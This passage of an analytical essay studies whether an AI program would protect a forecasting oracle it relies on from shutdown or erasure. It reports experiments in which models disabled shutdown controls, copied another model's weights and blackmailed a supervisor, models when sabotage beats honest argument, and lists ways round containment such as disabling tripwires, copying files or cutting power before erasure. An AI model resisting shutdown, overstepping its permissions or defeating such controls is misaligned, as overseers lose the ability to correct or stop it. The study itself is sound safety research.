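A threat to remove the oracle can also lower the program's estimate of what the oracle is worth. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a person's request for a shutdown is evidence that carrying on may lead to bad outcomes. He is discussing agents that face their own shutdown, but the point applies at least as well to a tool. If the IT department wants the oracle offline by Friday, the department may have discovered that the forecasts are no good. Suppose the notice raises the program's estimate of the chance that the oracle is worthless from 5% to 60%. The expected value of access over 20 decisions, which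 is 8 if the oracle is sound, then falls from 7.6 to 3.2.

This only works if the overseers' reason is relevant to the program's goal. The department might be shutting the oracle down because it leaks patients' dietary records. If the program's goal concerns only food spending, learning of the leak would not make it value the forecasts any less.

Thorstad's other point does not depend on evidence. His dog would rather eat something disgusting that it finds on a walk than leave it alone, but prefers to drop it once he asks. Similarly, an agent that cares about respecting people's preferences can want to keep its oracle until somebody asks for it back. Such an agent has a goal besides low spending. Thorstad thinks that people who predict resistance need to show that agents will lack such goals, but a company relying on these goals also needs to show that its program has them.

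### From having a reason to blocking a shutdown

The argument so far gives the user a reason to keep an oracle running, whether by paying the electricity bill or by disabling the off switch, but it does not show that the user will do either. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that something would help many agents achieve their goals from the claim that those agents will pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Similarly, Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth.

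The source of the threat matters. If the oracle is about to go offline because of an unpaid bill, the program can pay the bill and has nothing left to sabotage. Paying doesn't help if the overseers have decided to switch the oracle off.

Suppose the overseers in the 20-decision example threaten a shutdown, and the program can either argue its case or resort to sabotage. Arguing takes 0.1 in effort and lowers the risk of shutdown from 25% to 15%. Sabotage takes 0.2 and removes the risk completely, but there is a 30% chance that somebody catches the program and imposes a penalty of 5. Arguing is worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 and sabotage is worth 2 − 0.2 − 1.5 = 0.3, so the program argues. Changing a single detail can reverse this choice.

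| Situation | Value of arguing | Value of sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 100 decisions left instead of 20 | 3.9 | 8.3 |
| No chance of getting caught | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Overseers refuse to listen | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Program counts sabotage itself as a loss of 3 | 0.7 | −2.7 |

Higher stakes favour sabotage because its benefit grows while its drawbacks stay the same. With these numbers, the program switches to sabotage when it has at least 27 decisions left. Overseers who refuse to listen can cause the same switch even if the stakes don't change, because they make honest argument useless. If the overseers disagree, the program can take a course between honest argument and sabotage by appealing to whichever manager wants to keep the oracle.

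A program that counts sabotage as a loss in itself is like Thorstad refusing to rob the bank. But with 100 decisions left, even that program would choose sabotage, by 5.3 to 3.9. Thorstad mainly disputes the much stronger claim that many agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He argues that only a dramatically misaligned agent would do that. Keeping a forecasting service running past Friday takes a much smaller fault, perhaps only valuing obedience slightly too little.

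Some people respond that a superintelligent agent would find the costs of such methods low. Gallow objects that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so calling the costs low already assumes something about its desires. This objection seems right about the weight the program gives a penalty, but it doesn't apply to the 30% chance of getting caught, which depends on the program's skill and on how closely anyone is watching.

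### When the user only carries out plans

A passive actor only carries out the oracle's plans, so it doesn't compare arguing and sabotage as options. But a plan for a year-long goal may still include a step that protects the oracle. Suppose the canteen program queries the oracle for a plan to keep food spending as low as possible over the year. The plan could include a Thursday email to the finance director estimating what Friday's shutdown would cost.

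The email comes from the program's year-long goal, not from anything peculiar to this oracle. If the program asks only for the cheapest order this week, the email serves no purpose, and a planner that sticks to the question will leave it out. If a different planner of equal ability receives the original question, and the program will depend on it for the rest of the year, that planner will probably propose a similar email on its own behalf. In the thin sense in which a program can wish for something, the email therefore expresses the program's wish, even though the oracle supplied reasoning that the program could not have done itself.

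If the program asks only about this week's order and the reply still includes an email to the finance director, the oracle may well have a goal of its own, because the email serves no purpose in that question. Deleting the email and asking again for the year-long plan is a poorer test. An oracle with no goals of its own might then suggest telephoning the director, because keeping the oracle would still help with the year-long plan. A better test is to ask for the best plan assuming the oracle will go offline on Friday whatever anyone does. An oracle with no goals of its own then has no reason to include steps that protect it.

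### The timing problem

Another objection to instrumental convergence concerns goal preservation. Bostrom includes preserving one's own final goals among the convergent goals, on the grounds that an agent whose goals change will be less likely to achieve its current ones. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to your ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing your ends for good reasons. The convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality. But an agent does not violate means-rationality by abandoning a goal, because by the time it fails to take the means to that goal, it no longer has the goal.

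One of the paper's examples, as a critic simplified it, involves a painter called Marian. She wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. If she doesn't press a certain button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. She doesn't press it. According to the paper, Marian is never irrational in the means she takes. The critic replied that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and knows that she won't get one without pressing it. On this view, passing up a necessary means is irrational whether or not she still has the goal when the plan fails.

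Other readers objected that the argument fits only very short-sighted agents. An agent that judges the whole future by its present goal will see that losing that goal leads to worse results. Southan answered that short-sightedness is irrelevant. He accepts that preserving a goal is usually rational, and claims only that abandoning it is not irrational. He also says that the argument does not predict what any agent will do. The critics seem to have the better argument about agents that maximise expected utility, since such an agent uses its current goal to evaluate giving that goal up.

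Even so, preserving a goal isn't always the best way to serve it. Gallow finds that rational agents with random desires have some bias towards preserving them, but he also describes an agent, Sia, for whom doing so would be self-defeating. Sia wants only to press the left-hand of two buttons as often as possible, but pressing it replaces this desire with a desire to press the right-hand one. She can't press the left-hand button at all without accepting a change of goal.

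Even if Southan and colleagues are right about goals, the timing problem does not carry over easily to tools. Suppose the canteen program gives up its oracle on Friday. On Monday it still wants to keep spending low, but it has to choose a supplier without a forecast. Losing the oracle makes it harder to achieve a goal it still has, whereas Marian no longer has her goal by the second day. Southan and colleagues accept that it would normally be irrational to make sure now that you will later lack the means you need. They make an exception only when the means is the goal itself, and an oracle is not its user's goal.

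If, as the objection suggests, a program can abandon a goal without being irrational, it could respond to Friday's notice by ceasing to care about food spending. It would then have no reason to keep the oracle. But a company that bought the program to save money would hardly want this. The program would also be unlikely to choose it, because losing the forecasts would usually raise spending much less than no longer trying to save.

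## What tests of AI systems show about agents protecting what they depend on

The canteen program is hypothetical, and the calculations so far show only what it would have reason to do. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested what language models do when someone is about to take something away from them. The models in these experiments work as agents, meaning they can run commands and read the results as well as write text. No published experiment seems to test an agent that stands to lose an oracle it will want to consult again. In the closest experiments, the threat is to the agent's computer, another model or the agent itself.

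### A computer that is about to go away

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) ran the closest test. They gave ten models seven office jobs on a simulated computer, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbid. In one job, the agent must finish and submit some analyses before its virtual machine shuts down permanently. It may ask for an extension, and the shortcut is to interfere with the shutdown controls. Other jobs involve a training run that cost controls are about to stop, a limited quota of computing time, and notes that the agent could hide for its own later sessions.

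Each job came in eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. A script checked the state of the computer afterwards, so the main result didn't depend on the agent's own report. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each took it in about 17% of their runs and together account for two-thirds of the cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

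The version of the job made a large difference. Some of the counts below follow from percentage differences in the paper.

| Version of the job | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, approved procedure works | 4 |
| Same, but success is critical | 4 |
| Rules about the shortcut are vague | 14 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved procedure blocked | 37 |

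The two versions that allow the shortcut matter most for the oracle argument because they differ only in whether the shortcut helps. The agents almost stopped taking the shortcut when it no longer helped, which is hard to explain by confusion or clumsiness alone. But the rules allowed the shortcut in both versions, so the comparison doesn't show that usefulness leads agents to disobey.

The last row is better evidence of disobedience. Agents broke the rules about nine times as often when the approved procedure could not work, a situation like that of the program in the sabotage example, whose overseers refused to listen. Reviewers who read the transcripts confirmed 83 of the 86 cases, and in 74 of those the agent had tried the approved procedure first. Calling success critical had no effect, but this changed only the wording and did not increase the number of decisions the agent had to protect,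 for example from 20 to 100.

In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 blocked runs, but in only 4 of 18 when they had an approved way to report that they were stuck. Reminding them of the policy worked equally well.

These agents mostly needed the computer to finish their current job, whereas the canteen program already has this week's forecast and would be protecting later ones. The most similar test is the job with the hidden notes, because the benefit would arrive in a later session. But that job was one of four that together produced 13 of the 86 cases, in 960 runs. So there is decent evidence that some agents protect what they need for a current job, but very little that they protect what they will need later.

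### Another model

A study from the University of California seems at first even closer to the oracle case, because one AI system interferes with the shutdown of another. Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues called this behaviour "peer preservation". Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that they tested seven models as agents at a fictional company. The agent had to grade another model's work, or clear a server that held the other model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If it did the job properly, the other model would be shut down.

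All seven models sometimes prevented another model's shutdown, though the prompt contained no instruction to do so. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a good history with the other model, and Gemini 3 Pro copied the other model's weights to another server in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse the job openly and call it unethical. For inflated grades, the researchers counted only the inflation beyond that in a comparison condition where the company's documents didn't mention a shutdown.

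However, these agents did not depend on the model they protected. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the same group, explains that the shared history consisted of 47 rounds of trust games, which the researchers chose so that the other model would look irrelevant to current and future jobs. Agents protected even models that had treated them badly in the games, though less often. The design gave the agents little reason to think a trustworthy partner might be useful some day, although that belief would explain why a better history brought more protection.

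An independent replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, reran the scenarios with five models. The main text gives 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and history, while an appendix gives 100. The effect of a good history reappeared in most scenarios. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original researchers also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash in their own unchanged setup, so the 99.7% should not be treated as a stable property of that model.

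The replication also replaced the other model with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the agents protected the human about as much as they protected the other model. This counts against "AI solidarity", one of the explanations the original researchers offered in Fortune (2026). It is still possible, as they also suggested, that the models imitate how people in the training text protect each other, or that they have a general aversion to harming anyone.

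Two other results fit poorly with the idea that the agents were calculating how useful the other model was to them. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash protect the other model more often, but GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less often. In the Qwen3.5 family, the smaller models tended to be more protective than the larger ones, even though the larger ones should be better at working out what is useful.

This research points to a separate risk for oracles. If the canteen program's oracle presented itself as a friendly colleague, the program might protect it more than the oracle's forecasts justify. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models* includes a version in which the shared history is only chat about weather, travel and astronomy, and a talkative oracle might behave similarly between orders.

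### The agent itself

Most of the published experiments concern an agent's own shutdown. The largest is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, and Thorstad calls it the most comprehensive assessment so far. Thirteen models had to solve a list of maths problems and run a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, they received a message that running the command again would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

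How often the models resisted shutdown depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. When the prompt told them to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the prompt added that they should comply even if it interfered with the task. It fell to 2% only when the prompt said that the shutdown had priority over "literally any other instruction".

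Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, reran a similar test at Google DeepMind to find out why models resist. They used a stricter measure, on which anything except immediately running the command counted as a failure to comply. A model that tried to hand in its answers early would fail, for instance, so their rates are not comparable with Schlatter's. Gemini 2.5 Pro did the following over 1,000 runs per condition:

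| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and it must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown comes before everything else, and how to do so | 100% |
| Same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, over 500 runs each. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the models were trying to finish the maths and didn't know which instruction came first. They also found that Gemini often suspected a puzzle. In a third of the runs in the top row where it failed to comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. They did not test Grok 4, the model on which clearer instructions had worked least well.

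Readers of the post disagreed about how reassuring this is. One argued that an agent can work out that avoiding shutdown would help and still decide that obeying matters more. Clear instructions would then hide the reasoning without removing it. A co-author replied that he thought the results came from a narrow form of instrumental reasoning, in which the agent avoids shutdown because it would prevent the agent from finishing the task it has just received. He was much less worried by this than by a general tendency to preserve itself whatever the task.

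The narrow form matters for oracle users because a model that resists shutdown in order to finish the maths may also resist losing a tool it needs. If the resistance came from a survival instinct, we could infer almost nothing from it about how models treat their tools. The last row of the table also fits the narrow form, since a model with nothing left to do has nothing to gain by staying on, just as an oracle user has nothing to gain by keeping the oracle after its last answer.

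Task completion can't explain everything. In an Anthropic experiment that Thorstad recounts, Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it used the affair to blackmail the supervisor. In a later version, quoted under Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, most models still resorted to blackmail even though they had no explicit goal and the replacement model had the same priorities. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the setup. However, according to Kahn, Google DeepMind found in March 2026 that such behaviour dropped to almost nothing when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal. Business prompts almost never include that emphasis.

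Imitation of stories is the hardest explanation to test, because nobody in these studies trained a model on text without stories of AIs that resist shutdown. The replication of the peer study compared three training stages of one small model, OLMo-3-7B, and found that protective behaviour stayed roughly level overall. But the earliest version can't use tools, so the comparison starts after the model was trained on such stories. The office jobs offer some indirect evidence against pure imitation, because a model merely acting out a story would be less likely to stop when the shortcut became useless.

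### A test with an oracle

In a simple experiment on oracle users, an agent could do the canteen program's job, choosing between two suppliers for each order, and be scored on how many times it picks the right one. Without help it could only guess, but it could consult an oracle that is right 90% of the time. After one of the oracle's answers, the agent would see a notice that the oracle will go offline permanently before the next order. The researchers would vary how many orders remain: none, 1, 5, 20 or 100.

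If the oracle adds 0.4 correct choices per order, keeping it is worth 0, 0.4, 2, 8 or 40 correct choices, depending on how many orders remain. The agent should have an honest way to keep it, such as giving up some of its score to extend the service, and a forbidden one, such as changing a shutdown setting. The honest option is important because current models often obey a clear prohibition, so researchers who measured only sabotage might find none and wrongly conclude that the agent saw no value in the oracle. The amount of score the agent would give up shows whether it has a reason to keep the oracle, and the forbidden setting tests whether it will break a rule to do so.

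The rival explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | More orders remain | The oracle is no better than guessing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent works out what the oracle is worth | Protection rises | Protection stops |
| It wants to complete the task | Little change once any orders remain | Protection stops if it can finish without the oracle |
| It is unsure which instruction comes first | Little change, and a clear instruction ends it | Little change |
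| It imitates stories or avoids harming other agents | Little change | Protection continues |

An agent might also protect the oracle more during a longer job because the job seems more important, rather than because it has more use for forecasts. To check for this, some runs should have 20 orders left but fixed prices and guaranteed deliveries, so that forecasts are useless. Another control could threaten a service the agent never uses, to see whether it protects anything that looks valuable. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models* tested this by replacing the other model's weights with a customer database.

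The test would need many runs, because agents rarely break rules when an honest procedure works. If sabotage rose from 2% of runs with no orders left to 5% with 20 left, the test would need roughly 600 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Measuring how much score agents give up would probably take fewer runs, since every run produces a number.

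Finally, the researchers could repeat the experiment while telling the agent that only the current order counts towards its score. An agent that follows this episodic reward should give up nothing to keep the oracle, even with 100 orders left. If it still gives something up, it is pursuing something other than that score.

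## What a self-erasing oracle could be

One way to stop a program from protecting its oracle would be to leave nothing to protect after the oracle answers. Several designs could be called self-erasing, and they destroy very different things.

| Design | What it destroys | When | Who or what triggers it | Can the user ask again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | The oracle's memory of the question and answer | After every answer | The software that runs the oracle | Yes, straight away |
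| Timed shutdown | Nothing, but the oracle stops running | At a fixed time | A timer | Yes until then, and afterwards if somebody restarts it |
| Permanent erasure after one answer | Every copy of the oracle | After the first answer | The operators, or hardware that acts automatically | Only by getting a replacement oracle |
| Erasure of the means to rebuild | The oracle, its code, its training data and the know-how | After the first answer | Everyone who holds a part of these | Only if somebody works out how to build it again |

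Whether a design changes the user's reason to keep its oracle depends on the last column. "Erasure" also has an unrelated meaning in work on counterfactual oracles, which earn a reward only in the rare cases where nobody reads the answer. In that work it refers to those cases, and the oracle itself is not erased.

### Resetting the oracle after every answer

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom credit the philosopher Toby Ord with the idea of resetting an oracle after each answer. They were concerned that an oracle could use a series of answers to manipulate people. Suppose the canteen company asks its oracle on Monday what rice will cost in a year. The oracle gives its best estimate, but it could do better with more computers. If it still cares about that question on Tuesday, when the company asks about lorries, it can word its answer so that the company buys more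 hardware. It could also steer the company over many weeks, in steps too small to look odd. A reset prevents both, because Tuesday's oracle has no record of Monday's question and no plan to continue. Armstrong's companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, ranks resets as more useful than running the oracle inside nested virtual machines or restricting what people tell it.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom admit that a reset makes no difference to an oracle that values other oracles like itself. Even without a memory, such an oracle can predict on Monday that a similar oracle will answer on Tuesday, and it can slant its own answer to help that oracle.

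A reset can also fail because the user supplies the memory that was erased. When a simple program pastes each answer into the next question, the oracle reads its own earlier answers, so a plan spread over twenty rounds can survive the nineteen resets between them. Engineers who rely on resets therefore have to check what goes into the questions.

The canteen program still has a reason to keep its oracle, because it can ask again after a reset. In the 20-decision example, access is still worth 8, and removing the 25% risk of shutdown is still worth 2. The forecasts might get slightly worse if the oracle had been learning from past deliveries. If its accuracy fell from 90% to 85%, access would be worth 7 and removing the risk would be worth 1.75. This isn't a criticism of Ord's proposal, which was about the oracle's behaviour rather than the user's.

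Later work on containment mostly uses resets to make testing safer. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, want a "secure reset" that returns the hardware to a pristine state after each test. Deleting files isn't enough, because an AI might rewrite the firmware, store information that lasts until the next test, or recover deleted files from unused disk space. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, also suggest stopping an AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. They class this as medium containment, which means responsible developers would probably accept the drawbacks. But they found that every major sandboxing tool they examined had had critical vulnerabilities in the previous two years, and an AI that escaped its sandbox could leave notes for itself in places the reset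 doesn't erase.

*Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) had already defined the AI confinement problem and proposed a protocol for more secure confinement. A 2012 HotAir article that quotes him, *To avoid doom, humanity must build a prison for dangerous artificial intelligence*, lists regular resets as a last resort, along with slowing the AI down and cutting its power. People who run a contained AI generally expect to use it again after a reset, so these proposals leave their access intact.

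### Time limits and the problem of the clock

A time limit can apply to a single answer or to the oracle's whole period of service. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* considers the first kind, a rule that the oracle must answer within a certain time. But the oracle has to interpret the rule, and Armstrong regards defining space and time as the biggest challenge for this kind of control. An oracle that can redefine its own clock could satisfy the rule and still take any amount of time to answer.

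Armstrong gives what he admits is a trivial example from ethics. Suppose an oracle accepts that it is not a crime to painlessly kill someone who will die within a microsecond anyway, if doing so gains some other good. If the oracle can also redefine millennia as seconds, the exception may cover far too many people. He suggests that an oracle might learn about time during training from the ticking of a clock, so that nobody has to define it exactly. But the oracle may understand time differently once it leaves training.

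A timer on the power supply avoids this problem because it works whatever the oracle believes about time. But it can give the user more reason to interfere than an uncertain threat does. Suppose the oracle will stop after 5 of the 20 decisions. The canteen program gains 5 × 0.4 = 2 from it and loses the other 15 × 0.4 = 6. It would give up to 6 to have the timer cancelled, three times what it would give to remove a 25% risk of losing the oracle at the start. Getting somebody to restart the oracle afterwards would also be worth 6, since the timer leaves it intact.

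Babcock and colleagues discuss another kind of automatic shutdown, the tripwire, which stops an AI when it detects an anomaly, such as a sign that the AI is planning to deceive its developers or has modified itself. A tripwire responds to what the AI does, so an oracle that behaves well can keep answering indefinitely. Babcock and colleagues warn that developers may ignore or disable a tripwire that seems to raise false alarms. A program that depends on the oracle would have a reason to disable the tripwire even when the alarms are real, as long as the oracle's forecasts stay accurate.

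### A new genie for every question

The idea of destroying an oracle after one question is older than the 2012 paper. In December 2010, the AI-safety researcher Paul Christiano worked it out in some detail in a forum post, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* He imagined a genie that is much cleverer than all human scientists. It wants to destroy civilisation, but it cares more about being released into another world instead of being destroyed itself. The genie is in a bottle and can speak only through a filter, and its owner can conjure new genies at will.

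Suppose the owner wants a proof of a theorem. Reading the genie's proof would be dangerous, because even a valid proof could contain a hidden threat or trick. The genie therefore gives its proof to the filter, which checks it and reports to the owner only whether the genie succeeded. The filter accepts messages for ten minutes and always reports exactly when that time is up, so the genie can't signal anything through its timing. The owner releases a genie that succeeds and destroys one that fails, then conjures another for the next question.

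The owner can extract a whole proof, written as a string of 0s and 1s, from these yes-or-no answers. The owner first asks for a proof one symbol long, then two symbols, and so on until a genie succeeds. The owner then asks new genies for a proof of that length beginning with 0, or failing that with 1, and settles each remaining symbol in the same way. The result is the shortest proof the genies could find, or the first in alphabetical order if there are several, so no genie gets to choose which proof the owner sees.

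This takes about two questions per symbol, but Christiano also describes a faster method that needs about 80 questions for a proof a trillion symbols long. About 40 questions find the proof's length, since each answer can halve the range of possible lengths and 40 halvings can narrow a trillion possibilities to one. Roughly 40 more determine how many random constraints to add so that only one proof satisfies them all. A final genie can then pass that proof through the filter, because it has no other message to send.

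In Christiano's version for real AI, the genie is a program whose goal is for a reward button to be pushed before a punishment button. The owner looks at the output, then destroys the program whatever the output is and pushes the appropriate button. Each program is therefore an oracle that gives one answer, limited to one bit except in the final round. Christiano later added a note to the post saying that the scheme "doesn't work at all" and referring readers to the comments. One objection there was that the genies might coordinate without any contact.

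Even if every genie behaved, the scheme would still leave the owner with a reason to protect its supply of answers. After 30 of the 80 questions, losing the current genie would be a minor nuisance, but losing the ability to conjure new ones would mean losing the whole proof. An agent in the owner's position therefore has a strong reason to protect that ability, though little reason to protect any particular genie.

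### Software that runs only once

Permanent erasure also needs a trigger that the user can't ignore. If the canteen program has the oracle on its own computer, it could ignore an instruction to delete the oracle after use, or copy the files before obeying it.

Cryptographers have studied this problem for other purposes, such as electronic coins that nobody can spend twice. *One-Time Programs* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) describes programs that a user can run once, on any input, and that reveal nothing beyond that one result. The paper points out that software alone can't achieve this, since anyone can copy it and run it again.

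Their solution adds a simple piece of hardware, a one-time memory device that holds two secret keys. The user enters 0 or 1, the device returns the matching key, and the user can never get the other one. The program is encrypted, and running it requires a key for each bit of the input. In outline, the canteen program would write its question as a string of bits and collect one key per bit. Those keys let it compute the answer to that question only. Any other question would differ in at least one bit, and the program can no longer get the key for that bit's other value.

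The device can "self-destruct" without erasing anything. Goldwasser and colleagues considered a device that wipes both keys after use, but preferred one that sets a tamper-proof bit and then refuses every further request. They assume that an attacker may learn anything the device reads, so it's safer if the device never touches the unused key, even to delete it. The unused key stays in memory, where the user can't reach it.

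A one-time program restricts only the person who receives it. Its maker may still have the original program and could issue another copy. The erasure is permanent only if the maker also destroys the original.

Goldwasser and colleagues extend the idea to programs that run a fixed number of times. This is convenient, but it brings back the user's reason to protect the oracle. After a ten-answer oracle gives its first answer, the canteen program has nine more to protect, worth 3.6 in the usual example, whereas a one-answer oracle would leave it with none.

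On ordinary computers, single use requires trusted hardware, but quantum physics might make that hardware unnecessary. *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited* (2024) starts from the no-cloning theorem. Because there is no general way to copy quantum information, encoding a program in a suitable quantum state might prevent copying. But a user with a quantum computer might run the program, extract part of the answer, and then reverse the computation. *Query-Limited RAM Programs and their Applications* (2026) points out that this doesn't correspond to "one query" in any physical sense, which makes security hard even to define, and proposes quantum programs that allow a limited number of queries.

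More simply, the operator could keep the oracle on its own server and let the canteen program send its question from outside. The program would never hold a copy, and the operator would erase the oracle. This arrangement depends more on the operator's reliability than on the cryptography.

### How much has to be destroyed

Suppose the company deletes the oracle from its server after one answer but keeps a backup. In practice, this is a reset, because the company can load the backup and ask another question of an oracle that remembers nothing.

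Finding every exact copy may not be enough either. Armstrong's companion paper lists what a rule about "the oracle" would have to cover, including the physical machine, copies of its code, slightly modified copies, code that behaves similarly, and any group of smaller programs that together act as the oracle would. Armstrong was considering how to tell an oracle to stay in its box, but engineers who wanted to erase one would have the same trouble deciding what counts as the oracle.

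Destroying the code and training data would make a replacement harder to build. The know-how is much more difficult to destroy, because some of it is in the engineers' heads and some may be in published papers, so no single person or device can erase it. Even if everyone involved cooperated, outsiders might still know that somebody had built a working oracle, and they would then know that the attempt was worth making.

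Christiano considered destroying only the information about an AI's goals. He was concerned that an AI might help a future AI escape and accept punishment if it trusted that AI to reward it later. Destroying all information about the first AI's goals would prevent this, because no later AI would know what to reward it with. The only schemes he could think of involved running the AI on a quantum computer and relying on the second law of thermodynamics. He called this completely impractical unless human-level AI was a very long way off.

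### The costs of a single answer

Babcock and colleagues call a containment measure "heavy" if it severely reduces an AI's performance or usefulness, or makes it much harder to develop. They thought competitive projects would find the measures proposed by then too burdensome. Destroying an oracle after one answer is clearly a heavy measure.

The user can't ask a follow-up question. Suppose the canteen program asks whether Thursday's lorry will be late, and the oracle says yes. The program can't then ask whether the delay is ten minutes, which wouldn't matter, or two days, which would. It has to anticipate every ambiguity before it sees the answer. Restricting the oracle to a short list of permitted answers makes this worse. According to Armstrong's companion paper, an oracle that can say only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" would take much longer to manipulate anyone. But users also need more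 follow-up questions to learn anything from such an oracle, and they can't ask any if it answers only once. Even Christiano's fast method would use up about 80 oracles on a single proof.

Nobody can build up a track record for a one-answer oracle. Armstrong suggests asking an oracle questions that people could answer themselves, given enough time, and checking a random selection of its answers afterwards. He thinks about a thousand checks would give a good estimate of its trustworthiness. If an oracle is right 90% of the time, that many checks would measure its accuracy to within about two percentage points. But if an oracle is equally likely to be 90% accurate or guessing between two options, one correct answer raises the chance that it's the accurate kind from 50% to only 64%, and by then the oracle is gone. A company could test and erase a thousand oracles built to the same design, but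 their record would help only if the next one turned out the same.

The user also can't check one answer against another, for instance by asking three times and taking the majority answer. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests instead putting the same question to several slightly different oracles that can't communicate, so that a lie works only if they all choose the same one. The oracles can still be erased afterwards, but the user has to pay for each one.

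If the answer proves disastrous, investigators have no oracle left to examine. Babcock and colleagues want developers to be able to add monitoring to an AI and run it again on the same inputs with the same result, to study its faults. Permanent erasure makes that impossible. The company could keep detailed logs, but very detailed ones might help somebody rebuild the oracle.

Finally, each new question requires a new oracle. A forecast is worth £180 to the canteen company, so a one-answer oracle is worth building only if it costs less than that. If a replacement also costs less than £180, the program still has a reason to seek one for next week's order, so erasure changes very little. Erasure removes that reason if a replacement costs more, but at that price the company would never have built the first oracle for a forecast.

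Using an oracle for only one answer therefore makes sense mainly when the first question is worth more than an oracle costs and every later question is worth less. A hospital trying to find the source of a deadly outbreak might be in that position, but a program that orders food every week is not, unless someone prevents it from getting a replacement at any price.

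## How a user could keep the benefit after the oracle is erased

Permanent erasure destroys the oracle, but the decisions that the user wanted help with remain. In the 20-decision example, each answer raises the expected result by 0.4. A one-answer oracle helps with one decision and leaves the user to guess the other 19, and answers to those would be worth 19 × 0.4 = 7.6. If an attempt to keep the benefit succeeds with probability *p* and costs *c*, the user gains by making it whenever

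*p* × 7.6 > *c*

An attempt that loses the user 0.5 is therefore worth making if it has more than about a 6.6% chance of success, assuming that success restores the full benefit before the second decision. Each further decision that passes before the benefit is restored reduces what the user regains by 0.4.

Before the first question, a planned erasure gives the user more reason to interfere than the 25% risk of shutdown did. Removing that risk was worth 2, but preventing the erasure is worth 7.6 because it is otherwise certain to happen after one answer. After subtracting the same effort and expected penalty as in the earlier example, the sabotage is worth 7.6 − 0.2 − 1.5 = 5.9, compared with 0.3 before.

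### Copying the oracle or stopping the erasure

The simplest method is to copy the oracle before asking it anything. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* counts copying as one of the great advantages of software, because developers can train an AI in a skill once and then copy it as often as they like. Erasing the oracle gives up this advantage, but a user that can read the oracle's files can regain it with enough disk space to store a copy. If the operator keeps the oracle on its own server, the user has to break in or get help from an insider.

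A user might also interrupt the erasure. If the system answers before it marks the oracle as used, the user can read the answer, cut the power before the system records the mark, and ask again after a restart. *One-Time Programs made Practical* (2019) avoids this by setting the mark as soon as the program starts. But then a crash halfway through uses up the program's only run, and the user gets nothing.

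Hardware that destroys itself is harder to cheat, but *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited* warns that its security depends on trusting the device to withstand a determined attacker. Such an attacker might use a side channel, such as the device's power consumption, to infer a secret. The paper also finds that some functions look highly random to anyone who gets a single answer, yet a quantum one-time program for them would reveal the entire function. A user can therefore gain much more from holding the program than from asking it one question.

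### Fitting later answers into the first

Under the definition of a one-time program in *Quantum one-time programs* (2012), the user can learn whatever the first output implies about other inputs. This exception is unavoidable, and it can be very large for an oracle because one long answer can settle many decisions.

If the user knows all 20 decisions in advance, it can ask for a 20-bit answer, in which each bit (a 0 or 1) indicates the better option in one decision. If the oracle is right 90% of the time about each decision, this one answer gives the user the full benefit of 8. The user then loses nothing when the oracle is erased, so it has no reason to resist the erasure. That may satisfy overseers who only wanted to avoid a conflict over shutting the oracle off, but it won't satisfy those who wanted to limit how many decisions the oracle influences.

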